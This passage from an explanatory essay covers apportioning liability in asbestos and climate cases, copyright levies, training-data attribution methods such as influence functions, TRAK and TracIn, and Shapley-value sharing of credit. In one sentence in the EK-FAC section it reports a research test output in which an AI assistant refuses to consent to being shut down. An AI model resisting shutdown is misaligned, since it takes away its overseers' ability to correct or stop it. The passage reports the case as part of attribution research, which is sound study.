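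*Fairchild* did not decide whether each employer owed the whole loss or only a part. The House of Lords took up that question in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had breathed asbestos for six weeks at one company in 1958, for about six months at another in 1962, and for at least three short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The first company was insolvent, and the trial judge had held the second liable for the whole loss, less 20% for Mr Barker's failure to protect himself.

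Four of the five Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its own part of the risk. According to Law Gazette's *Damages in an indivisible injury case*, Lord Hoffmann reasoned that an employer was liable under *Fairchild* because it might have caused the disease, not because anyone had proved that it did. He concluded that fairness required the employers to divide the damages. Lord Rodger dissented, accusing the majority of rewriting the earlier decisions.

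Mr Patterson's case, which the Lords heard at the same time, shows most clearly what this ruling cost victims. Four employers had exposed him to asbestos. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure, were insolvent, as were their insurers. The other two accounted for the rest in roughly equal parts. On a $1 million claim, the *Barker* rule would have given his family about $168,000.

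Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma less than three months later. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes a responsible employer liable for "the whole of the damage", jointly and severally with any others. The *Compensation Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give as reasons that victims under *Barker* bore the risk of an employer's insolvency, that in practice they had to trace every employer to recover in full, and that claims would have taken longer when victims and their families were already suffering.

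An employer that pays can still seek contributions from the others, and a court normally sets each share according to the length of exposure. In a case like Mr Patterson's, each solvent employer would end up paying about $500,000 of a $1 million loss, although it caused about 8% of the exposure. The Act reduces this burden by empowering the Treasury to let employers and their insurers reclaim money from a national compensation scheme when another employer and its insurer are both insolvent.

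The Act does not cover lung cancer. At Work Partnership reports that in *Heneghan* (2016) the Court of Appeal extended *Fairchild* to lung cancer caused by asbestos, but held each employer liable only for its own portion, so the victim could recover only part of the damages. Two people who breathed the same dust in the same workplaces can therefore recover very different amounts if they develop different cancers.

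English judges also limit which harms they will treat this way. In *Wilsher* (1988), a negligent doctor gave a baby too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye disease. The excess oxygen could have caused it, but so could any of four conditions the baby had. The House of Lords refused to presume that the oxygen had caused the disease. In the asbestos cases, every possible source involved the same substance, so the limit works much like the American requirement that the products be interchangeable.

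### Tonnes of emissions

Greenhouse gases suit this kind of division unusually well because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and every emitter contributes to the same warming. A court therefore does not have to guess which company's gas did the damage, as it had to with DES pills.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, feared that a lake swollen by melting glaciers would flood his home. He sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting against the flood, based on an estimate of the company's share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim because the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years was only about 1%. But the judges said that a large emitter could, in principle, have to pay for protective measures in proportion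 to its share of emissions.

RWE paid nothing, so the principle was not needed to decide the case. Even a successful claim of this kind would recover little from each defendant. If protection cost $1 million, RWE's share would be $4,700, and the claimant would need to win against more than 200 companies of RWE's size to recover the full amount.

Vermont and New York have tried to avoid such piecemeal claims by billing many companies under one statute. Vermont's law, passed in 2024, applies to fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 1995 and 2024. State officials estimate what climate change has cost Vermont, and each company owes an amount based on its share of emissions. New York's similar law, signed in December 2024, fixes the total at $75 billion over twenty-five years. Companies can dispute their shares, but a smaller estimate of the damage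 would not reduce the total.

Business groups sued Vermont in December 2024, and a group of states led by West Virginia sued New York two months later, over their laws. In May 2025, before either state had billed a company, the federal government sued both, arguing among other things that the Clean Air Act overrides such laws. The objections mainly concern whether a state may charge companies for emissions around the world, not whether it can calculate their shares.

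### Paying without tracing the cause

A legislature can also compensate people without asking who caused each loss. The British *Mesothelioma Act 2014* set up a scheme for victims who cannot sue any employer or insurer. An applicant must show that an employer negligently or unlawfully exposed them to asbestos, but need not show whose fibre caused the disease. Insurers that currently sell cover to employers pay for the scheme through a levy, whether or not they insured the applicant's employer. The reserve that Congress set up after *Paroline* is a similar scheme.

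Copyright law has used levies since 1965, when West Germany began charging for recording equipment because nobody could count the copies people made at home. Many European countries now add a charge to the price of blank media or devices and pass the money to collecting societies, which manage rights for large numbers of creators. In *Padawan* (2010), the European Union's Court of Justice allowed countries to charge the levy on devices supplied to private individuals without proof that the buyers had copied anything. The court ruled out an indiscriminate levy that also covered equipment clearly meant for professional use.

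A levy still needs a rule for dividing the money. Under the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, makers and importers of digital audio recorders pay 2% of the price into a pool. One-third goes to songwriters and music publishers, and two-thirds to performers and record companies. Within those groups, the shares depend on figures such as sales and broadcasts, since nobody knows which recordings people copied. This resembles market share liability, except that it divides a payment among creators rather than damages among wrongdoers. A song receives too much or too little when its sales don't reflect how often people copied it.

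A blanket licence permits use of everything in a catalogue for a single fee. American radio stations buy these licences from societies such as ASCAP and BMI, often for a percentage of their revenue, and can then play any song in the catalogue as often as they like. The television network CBS challenged the practice as price-fixing, but in 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat it as automatically illegal, partly because negotiating individually with thousands of copyright owners would be so expensive.

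The parties negotiate the fee, or a judge sets it if they cannot agree, so nobody has to calculate how much of a station's revenue each song produced. The society then divides the money largely by counting or sampling performances, which is possible because a station can log every song it plays. There is no such log of the training items that influenced a model's output, so a society dividing fees for their use would have to choose a substitute measure, such as the number of words, or estimate each item's influence.

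## How do attribution methods score a training example?

A society that divides fees by influence needs a number for each work. The leave-one-out effect would provide one, but measuring it requires an extra training run for every item. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million short texts. Leaving out each text in turn would mean training that model 365 million times, which would take a single machine more than 41,000 years if each run took an hour.

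Retraining once per item would not be enough, because the result varies by chance from run to run. Park, Georgiev and colleagues point out in *TRAK* (2023) that the data cannot explain this variation. A careful researcher would therefore train several models with the item and several without it, then compare the averages.

Most attribution methods avoid this expense by starting from the finished model and calculating how it would have changed.

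### The influence function

The basic calculation works out what would happen if one example counted slightly less in training, then extends that trend until the example does not count at all. Statisticians developed it decades ago for much smaller problems; one study from 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

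Write θ for the model's parameters, z for a training example and L(z, θ) for the loss on that example. The derivation assumes that training has found the parameters θ̂ with the lowest possible average loss over all n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The average loss is flat at its lowest point, so its gradient there, ∇R(θ̂), is zero. Each example still pulls the parameters towards values that would lower its own loss, but these pulls cancel out.

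Now add a small extra weight ε to the example z, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Every example already has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z completely. The pulls no longer cancel at θ̂, and the lowest point moves by some amount Δ to a place where they do:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If the move is small, the first term is roughly HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for every parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope in one parameter changes as another parameter changes, so the whole table describes how sharply the average loss curves. The second term is roughly ε∇L(z, θ̂), because moving by Δ alters it only by the product of two small quantities. Solving for Δ gives:

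Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, which converts a pull on the parameters into the distance they move. Setting ε to −1/n gives the move that follows from removing z. The last step is to multiply that move by the gradient of the loss on the output:

estimated effect of z = (1/n) × ∇L(output, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adding up the products. A positive result means that removing z would raise the loss on the output, so z made the output more likely. For a model that composes music, the loss is the negative of the log-probability, so the formula estimates the same kind of effect that was 3 for the ballad in the earlier example.

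Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples to a change in the parameters. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the same pull moves the parameters a hundred times as far in the second direction, because few other examples constrain them there. This is why an unusual example can have a large influence. In a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made the model less sure about a particular test image of a 7, because the model treated them as very different from that image. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out of the influence calculation, every training image of a 7 appeared to help.

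### Four numbers

A model with one parameter shows where the estimate goes wrong. The parameter, θ, is the model's prediction for every example. The training data are 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the loss on each value z is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ is 6.

The gradient of the loss on a value z is θ − z, which for 12 is 6 − 12 = −6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the 12 will move the parameter by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, from 6 to 4.5. The parameter's true value after the removal is 4, the mean of 2, 4 and 6.

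The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples. After the 12 is removed, only three examples hold the prediction in place, so it moves further. The derivation omits this effect because it treats the product of two small quantities as zero. For a mean, the prediction always moves n/(n − 1) times as far as estimated. That is a third further with four examples, 1% further with a hundred, and almost exactly as far with a million.

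Suppose the output of interest is the loss on a test value of 10. The loss is ½(10 − 6)² = 8 before the removal and ½(10 − 4)² = 18 after it, so it rises by 10. The gradient of the loss at 6 is 6 − 10 = −4, so the influence function predicts a rise of (−4) × (−1.5) = 6.

Half of the missing 4 comes from the first error. The parameter moved by 2 instead of 1.5, and the extra 0.5 at a slope of 4 adds 2. The other half comes from the estimate following a straight line while the loss curves upwards. Over a move of 2, the curve rises above the line by ½ × 2² = 2. This second error also shrinks quickly as moves get smaller. With 100 training values, still averaging 6 and still including the 12, the true rise is about 0.244 and the estimate is 0.24.

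Removing several examples at once brings the errors back, which matters when a contribution is an author's collected works rather than one page. In the example of the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, the influence function predicts that removing the 6 alone will have no effect. Its prediction for removing both the 6 and the 12 is therefore 4.5, the same as for removing the 12 alone, but the correct answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) describes this problem and adds a further term to the formula to reduce it.

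Koh and Liang also tried the formula on a realistic problem that suits its assumptions. They built a simple statistical model that predicted whether a diabetic patient would soon return to hospital, using 127 facts about each patient. From the 20,000 patients in the training data, they removed children who had not returned, leaving only four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of these mistakes, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned pushed the prediction one way and the fourth pushed it the other.

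### What the large-model methods need

Large language models make attribution difficult because their training rarely reaches a minimum, the Hessian is far too big to write down, and calculating even one gradient for each training example takes a lot of compute. The best-known methods deal with these difficulties differently. The table lists what each method needs besides the training data, which outsiders usually do not have.

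| Method | What else it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | The finished model | A one-off estimate of the curvature, then a gradient for every item searched |
| TRAK | Several models, usually each trained on part of the data | Those training runs, and a gradient for every item under each model |
| LoGra, TrackStar | The finished model | About one pass over the data, then a large store of compressed gradients |
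| TracIn | Copies of the model saved during training | A gradient for every item under each copy |
| SOURCE | Copies saved at several stages of training | Curvature and gradients at each stage |
| MAGIC | A training run that engineers can repeat exactly | A replay of the run for each output |
| Datamodels | The means to train many models from scratch | Thousands of training runs or more |

### Approximating the curvature

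In a neural network that has not reached a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions and not at all in others. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or may give an estimate in the wrong direction. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replace the Hessian with a related table, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. They also add a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the four-number example, damping of 0.5 would raise the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and reduce the estimated move from 1.5 to 1.

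With these changes, the score instead approximates what would happen if engineers added or removed an example while keeping the model's parameters and outputs close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger changes, such as a model reorganising how it represents its data partway through training. Such changes might appear if a developer retrained the model from scratch.

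The next problem is the size of the full table, which would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing it down by approaching the answer in small steps, but an accurate result can take thousands of steps, and each takes at least as much computation as calculating a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used a shortcut called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full table has a trillion entries. The two small tables have two million entries between them, and EK-FAC then fits another million numbers to correct the result.

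Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study models of up to 52 billion parameters. One of their test outputs was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with a crew to stay. The scores covered only some of the parameters because the researchers treated the rest, including those of the attention layers, as fixed.

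Once the curvature took little compute to calculate, the gradients of the training items took the most. Calculating them for the entire training set costs about as much as training the model, which can run to millions of dollars, and a simple implementation repeats the work for each output. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. First, they calculated gradients only for the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the output. This biases the results, since it can exclude passages that are related in meaning but use different words. Second, they compressed the gradients of many outputs so that hundreds fit in memory together and each training gradient had to be calculated only once for all of them. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the training data and probably missed some more influential passages.

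### Compressing the gradients

Storing the training gradients would avoid recalculating them, but each gradient contains one number for every model parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a single gradient takes up about 16 gigabytes. Random projection makes each gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, guarantees that the dot products between pairs of gradients stay roughly the same.

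TRAK builds on this result. Park and colleagues first replace the network with a logistic regression that behaves much like it near the finished parameters. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and here the inputs are the network's gradients. They then compress these gradients and apply a standard formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression. The formula includes a correction like the one that turns 1.5 into 2 in the four-number example, but Park and colleagues dropped it after finding that it made little difference.

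To reduce the effect of chance, Park and colleagues average the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Training on random parts also helps with duplicates, because some of the models see only one of two copies. They then set the smallest scores to zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few examples. That assumption came from earlier work on neural networks, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence on their language models was spread over many passages. A royalty scheme that set the smallest scores to zero would pay nothing to very small contributors, much as section 36 of the Restatement excuses wrongdoers who contributed very little to a harm.

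The table of random numbers can become too large. Compressing each example's gradient to about 4,000 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model would require a table of 128 terabytes. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, a method that reduces this to about one gigabyte. Within each layer, a gradient combines the layer's inputs with the error signals that reach its outputs. Both are shorter lists of numbers than the gradient, and LoGra compresses them before combining them, so it never builds the full gradient.

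Choe and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a billion-token sample of web text. Scoring the sample for 256 outputs with EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about $45,000 at the price they quote. At the speeds they measured, LoGra would take about 59 hours to calculate and store the compressed gradients, and less than two hours to score the 256 outputs. The stored gradients take up 3.5 terabytes. At the same rate, gradients for Llama 3's full training set of 15 trillion tokens would take up more than 50,000 terabytes. Choe and colleagues did not have that training set, and assumed that it included most of their sample.

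TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines compressed gradients with an estimate of the curvature. It scores each of the 365 million texts directly, without first searching for shared words. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the model and the size of the dataset.

Engineers have continued to reduce the computing resources that attribution needs. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four processors, although each test scored only 512 training passages. Nautiyal's *Traceprop* (2026) saves compressed gradients during training, which calculates gradients anyway. This added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a model with a billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, but a developer has to decide to do it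 before training starts.

Some refinements make the scores more useful but take them further from the leave-one-out effect. For example, a few items with very large gradients can top the list for almost every output, so Choe and colleagues divided each item's score by a measure of its influence on itself. Items with a particular connection to the output now rank higher, but the score no longer estimates the effect of removing the item.

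Another adjustment raises the scores of text that a model has learned well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident of it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the usual loss produces a gradient only one-hundredth as large as an alternative loss based on the odds. A sentence that taught the model a fact may therefore get a low score because the model learned it thoroughly. The alternative loss restores the score, although it is not the loss that training minimised. In their tests, this change helped the scores predict the results of retraining.

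### Following the training run

The influence function uses only the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which uses changes in the loss during training. Each time training uses an example, the loss on the output of interest falls or rises a little. The example's score is the total of these falls minus the total of the rises. If training uses one example at a time, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the fall in the loss between the start and end of training.

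Real training processes examples in batches, because taking them one at a time would be far too slow, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains. Nobody wants to recalculate the loss at every step, either. The practical version of TracIn therefore uses copies of the model saved at intervals. For each copy, it multiplies the gradient on the output by the gradient on the example and by the size of the training step, then adds up the results:

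TracIn score = sum over saved copies of [step size × ∇L(output, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)]

A positive product means that a training step on the example would also lower the loss on the output. The formula has no Hessian, so the model need not be at a minimum and no matrix has to be inverted, but it assumes that steps are small and that training visits each example once between copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only some of the copies may reduce accuracy. The choice of copies also matters. In an image model, Garima and colleagues found that an early copy picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one picked out more mislabelled trucks. Late copies can be uninformative because gradients become small once the loss has levelled off.

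TracIn answers a different question, as the four numbers illustrate. Suppose the model starts with a prediction of 0 and makes one pass through the data, each time moving its prediction halfway towards the next value. The prediction ends at about 8.1 in the first order and 5 in the second, rather than at the mean. The table compares the effects on the loss for the test value of 10. The TracIn columns use the exact change in loss at each step.

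| Training value | Rise in loss if removed | Influence estimate | TracIn, order 2, 4, 6, 12 | TracIn, order 12, 2, 4, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.4 | −4 | 9.5 | −10 |
| 4 | −2.4 | −2 | 12.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 6 | 14.8 | 42 |

Removing the 2 would improve the fully trained model's prediction for 10. But when the 2 comes first, TracIn gives it a clearly positive score, because moving from 0 towards 2 brought the prediction closer to 10. When the 12 comes first, the 2 gets a score of −10. The version that uses saved copies depends less on order, since it ignores the exact order of the examples between copies.

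The influence estimates add up to zero, as they always do when training has reached a minimum, because the examples' gradients cancel there. Turning the estimates into percentage shares therefore requires a further rule. TracIn scores add up to a meaningful total, but some can be negative.

Garima and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is the worse test when the data contain near-copies, much as lawyers object to the but-for test when a harm is overdetermined. TracIn avoids the problem by crediting each copy for what happened when training used it. But it also credits examples for progress that later training steps undid.

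Other methods measure how much of each update's effect remains at the end of training. When the 12 comes first, it moves the prediction from 0 to 6. Each of the next three steps halves that effect, leaving 0.75 at the end. If training had skipped only the step on the 12, the final loss on the test value would have been about 4 higher, whereas the TracIn score for that step is 42. In a large model, these methods have to track an update's effect through every later step, using the curvature at each one.

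Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examine the errors in this approach. They define the correct answer as the change in the final model if one particular step had left out the example and everything else about the run had stayed the same. This is a narrower question than what a fresh training run would produce. Existing formulas assume that training subtracts each gradient directly, but developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients. A formula written for AdamW predicted the effect of skipping a step better than the existing ones did in all four settings they tested. The remaining error grew with the size of the training steps and with the number of steps between the example and the end of the run.

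*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes SOURCE as a compromise between the influence function and following every training step. SOURCE divides the run into a few stages and assumes that the curvature and the typical gradients stay constant within each. It therefore suits models trained in several stages and does not need a record of every step.

MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run to calculate exactly how the output would respond to a slight change in the weight of each training example. It covers all the examples at once, but engineers must repeat the calculation for each new output. They must also reproduce the original run, with the same starting parameters and data order. The calculated rate of change is exact, but it gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing an example completely.

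### Training on random subsets

Datamodels return to actual retraining, but use each retrained model to help score many examples. In the procedure Park and colleagues describe, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record how each model behaves on the output of interest. They then look for one score per example, so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the behaviour of the model trained on it.

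Training one model on each pair of the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 gives six models, which predict 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the means of their pairs. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 reproduce all of these predictions. The model trained on 4 and 12, for example, predicts 8, which is 2 + 6. The fit is exact because, when all subsets are the same size, each number adds a fixed amount to the mean. For a neural network the fit is only approximate, since two examples may contain the same information or may be useful only together. The fitting procedure also pushes weak scores to zero.

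A datamodel doesn't require gradients, saved copies or the assumption that training reached a minimum, so it works for any model that researchers can retrain. Its scores describe how the training procedure behaves on average, rather than how one particular model came about. Park and colleagues estimate that accurate scores may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. The amount of computation also limits methods based on the Shapley value, which likewise compare models trained on many different subsets.

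### Searching for similar text

Tools that need much less computation only look for training items that resemble the output. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives more weight to rare ones. In the version Grosse and colleagues used as a filter, a word found in 10 out of a million documents counts about 17 times as much as a word found in half of them. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an output word for word. Other tools compare the internal signals a model produces for two pieces of text.

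None of these tools estimates what would happen if a document were missing from the training data. BM25 does not use the model, so a document gets the same score for an output whether or not a model trained on it. Gradient-based methods can also score a document outside the training set, but that score estimates the effect of adding the document.

BM25 scores and influence scores can differ sharply. Two passages can get the same BM25 score if they contain the same words in a different order. But Grosse and colleagues found that influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases, so that words related to the answer came before words related to the question. Conversely, a search for shared words could easily miss the story about Hal, which shared few words with the assistant's refusal.

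Yu and colleagues include the text-search method BM25 in their comparisons as a reference point, and it can beat gradient methods at finding the documents that state a particular fact. Unlike an influence score, a text search can also prove that a passage was in the training data, by finding an exact match. A copyright claimant usually has to show this first.

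## How is credit shared when contributions overlap?

The leave-one-out effect fails in the same circumstances as the but-for test. Suppose Dora and Evan each have a web page that gives the height of a mountain, and Fay has one that gives the opening date of a bridge. A model trained on all three pages learns both facts. Assume for simplicity that one page is enough to teach a fact and that each fact is worth 1. Dora's and Evan's pages each have a leave-one-out effect of 0, because the other page would still teach the height, and Fay's has an effect of 1. The effects add up to 1 although the facts are worth 2, because neither Dora nor Evan gets credit for the mountain's height.

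When contributions need each other, the error is reversed, and removing them one at a time gives them too much credit. If a model can learn a translation only from an English page and its French version together, removing either page loses the whole translation. Each page then has an effect of 1, so their effects add up to 2 when there is only 1 to share. Overlap is the more pressing problem for AI, because different owners' data often contain the same material, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*.

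### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the result of a joint effort among its contributors. If the contributors join one at a time, each adds some amount to the result. A contributor's share, called the Shapley value, is the average of the amounts they add over every possible order of joining.

Any two of the three people at the parked car, Ann, Ben and Carl, could push it off the cliff. If they join one at a time, the first has no effect, the second sends the car over, and the third adds nothing. Each person comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one-third of the credit. Each person's leave-one-out effect is 0 because the other two could still push the car over.

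With many contributors it is easier to count groups than orders. Write v(S) for the value that a group S would produce without anyone else, |S| for the number of members in it, and n for the number of contributors. Then:

Shapley value of i = sum over every group S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller positive whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S arrive first, then i, then everyone else. Ann makes a difference only when she joins Ben alone or Carl alone. Each of those two groups has a weight of 1/6, so her share is again one-third.

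The model learns the height of the mountain from whichever of Dora's and Evan's web pages arrives first. Each comes before the other in half the orders, so Dora and Evan each get a share of 1/2. Fay's share is 1, and the three shares add up to the full value of 2.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole value.
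- Symmetry: two contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the value is the sum of two separate values, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that the first three of the Shapley value's axioms are obvious requirements in tort law. The victim should recover the whole loss and no more, people who played equal causal parts should pay equally, and someone who played no part should pay nothing. The fourth axiom, additivity, is less obvious, and they defend it with the example of a lake where polluters ruin two fish farms. A judge who tries the two losses separately should charge each polluter the same total as a judge who tries them together.

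They also explain why no one at the car is a cause under the but-for test. That test depends only on what each person adds to the full group, whereas the Shapley value also includes what each adds to smaller groups. In cases like this one, where the harm either happens or doesn't and no one's act can prevent it, a person's share is above zero exactly when that person is a cause under the NESS test.

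The formula can also distinguish between larger and smaller contributions. In another of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms discharge chemicals into a salmon pond, and more than 75 units will kill the fish. One firm discharges 50 units and the others 30 each. Removing the first firm's discharge would have saved the fish, but removing only one of the others' would not, so only the first firm is a but-for cause. Under the Shapley value, the first firm pays two-thirds of the loss and the others pay one-sixth each. If the loss were divided by quantity, as a court might divide greenhouse gas damage, the first firm would pay only 45%.

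### Shares and degrees of responsibility

The degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), gives different numbers for the same cases. Ann's push would have been decisive if one other person had not pushed, so k is 1 and her degree is 1/2. Ben and Carl also have a degree of 1/2, so the three degrees add up to 1½.

| Contributor | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
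| Each of the three people at the car | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each of the two pages about the mountain | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The firm that discharged 50 units | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Each firm that discharged 30 units | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Halpern himself calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition". One voter might control a block of 1,000 votes and be able to split it, while another controls a single vote. If both back the winner, the second voter still has a degree of 1/2, because one change, splitting the block evenly, would make the single vote decisive. Halpern suggests that some uses may need weights, or a degree that halves with each change required.

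Du and Chen (2026) use degrees of responsibility in *Audita*, a system for investigating accidents involving several AI agents, machines and people. *Audita* gives each party the strongest grade assigned to any of its messages, so a party can't change its grade by splitting one instruction across several messages. Shapley shares are easier to manipulate in this way.

### Dividing damages

Ferey and Dehez first applied these ideas to tort law in *How to share joint liability* (2013). Their fullest legal example, in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), is the case of Mrs Webb, who had polio as a child and later fell on a badly maintained forecourt at the bank where she worked. A hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust.

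The English Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 of the loss to the fall alone and £112,008 to the amputation. The bank had to bear all of the loss from the fall. The amputation would not have happened without negligence by both the bank and the hospital trust, but the court thought the trust much more to blame, so it assigned 25% of that loss to the bank and 75% to the trust. In total, the bank bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. The ordinary Shapley value would split the loss from the amputation equally, so the bank would have borne £109,949.

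Ferey and Dehez identify the court's division as a weighted Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value that drops symmetry so that a judge can take fault into account. They see the same method in the Restatement, which tells courts to divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. But the match is weak evidence that judges reason this way. Ferey and Dehez assume that nobody should pay less than the harm they would have caused alone, or more than the harm they added. They show that, when wrongdoers add to a harm one after another, any division within those limits is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. A split of 90% to 10% would have matched just as well, and the judge still has to choose the weights.

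No division of the loss from the two fires satisfies both limits. Under one limit, each party should pay at least the full loss, because either fire alone would have destroyed the property. Under the other, each should pay nothing, because neither fire added to the damage the other would have done. The Shapley value still assigns half the loss to each party, but only the axioms support that split.

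Deterrence is another argument for the Shapley value. Suppose two factories carelessly pollute a river, and either one's waste would have ruined it on its own. Under the but-for test neither pays, so neither has a reason to take care while the other is careless. Lando and Schweizer (2021) show in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that both the NESS test and the Shapley value solve this problem when the injurers act at the same time. They prefer the Shapley value, partly because it satisfies the axioms and partly because it can count benefits as well as harms.

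One of their own examples casts doubt on that second advantage. A doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse negligently fails to give it, so the patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. Suppose the death would have been a loss of $1 million and the patient's decline is a loss of $100,000. Under the formula, the doctor would owe $500,000, five times the actual loss, and the nurse would receive $400,000, a result few judges would order.

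Economists have also proposed the Shapley value for price-fixing cases, in which several companies must share the compensation owed to overcharged customers. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, argue that it is the best way to divide the compensation by relative responsibility, again because its axioms match what the law requires.

### Valuing data

Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to machine learning in *Data Shapley* (2019). Their contributors are data sources, either single examples or whole datasets, and v(S) is the performance score of a model trained only on the sources in S.

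An exact calculation would need a trained model for every group of contributors. Three contributors form seven groups, and n contributors form 2ⁿ − 1. For the 28,000 pieces of music in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the number of groups has 8,429 digits. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) therefore developed faster approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. A simple approach is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.

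Another approach is to treat each owner as one contributor. Wang and colleagues did this with four painters, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and fine-tuned an image model on different combinations of their work. Four painters can form only fifteen groups. The researchers expect the method to work best with a handful of owners, because a very small source would have such a small share that chance variation in training could outweigh it. The method is therefore unsuitable for crediting most people who have written web pages.

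Wang and colleagues also mention In-Run Data Shapley, which calculates the values while the model trains and so avoids retraining. It takes little computation because, in one small training step, the examples' combined effect on the loss is close to the sum of their separate effects. Each example's contribution therefore hardly depends on which others are present, and its Shapley value for that step is roughly its own effect, much as in TracIn. But the result divides up the progress made in one particular run, which is different from comparing models trained on different groups of data.

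Data Banzhaf uses a different average, which gives every group the same weight, as if a coin toss decided whether each of the other contributors took part. Researchers developed it to cope better with random variation between training runs. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total. For example, each person at the car has a value of 1/2, the same as their degree of responsibility.

Lawyers often need fewer numbers. In a case like Mrs Webb's, they need only one figure for each wrongdoer, the harm that each added in turn. Ferey and Dehez concede that asbestos cases are harder, and suggest using epidemiologists' estimates of the risk from different combinations of exposures.

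### Copying one's own page

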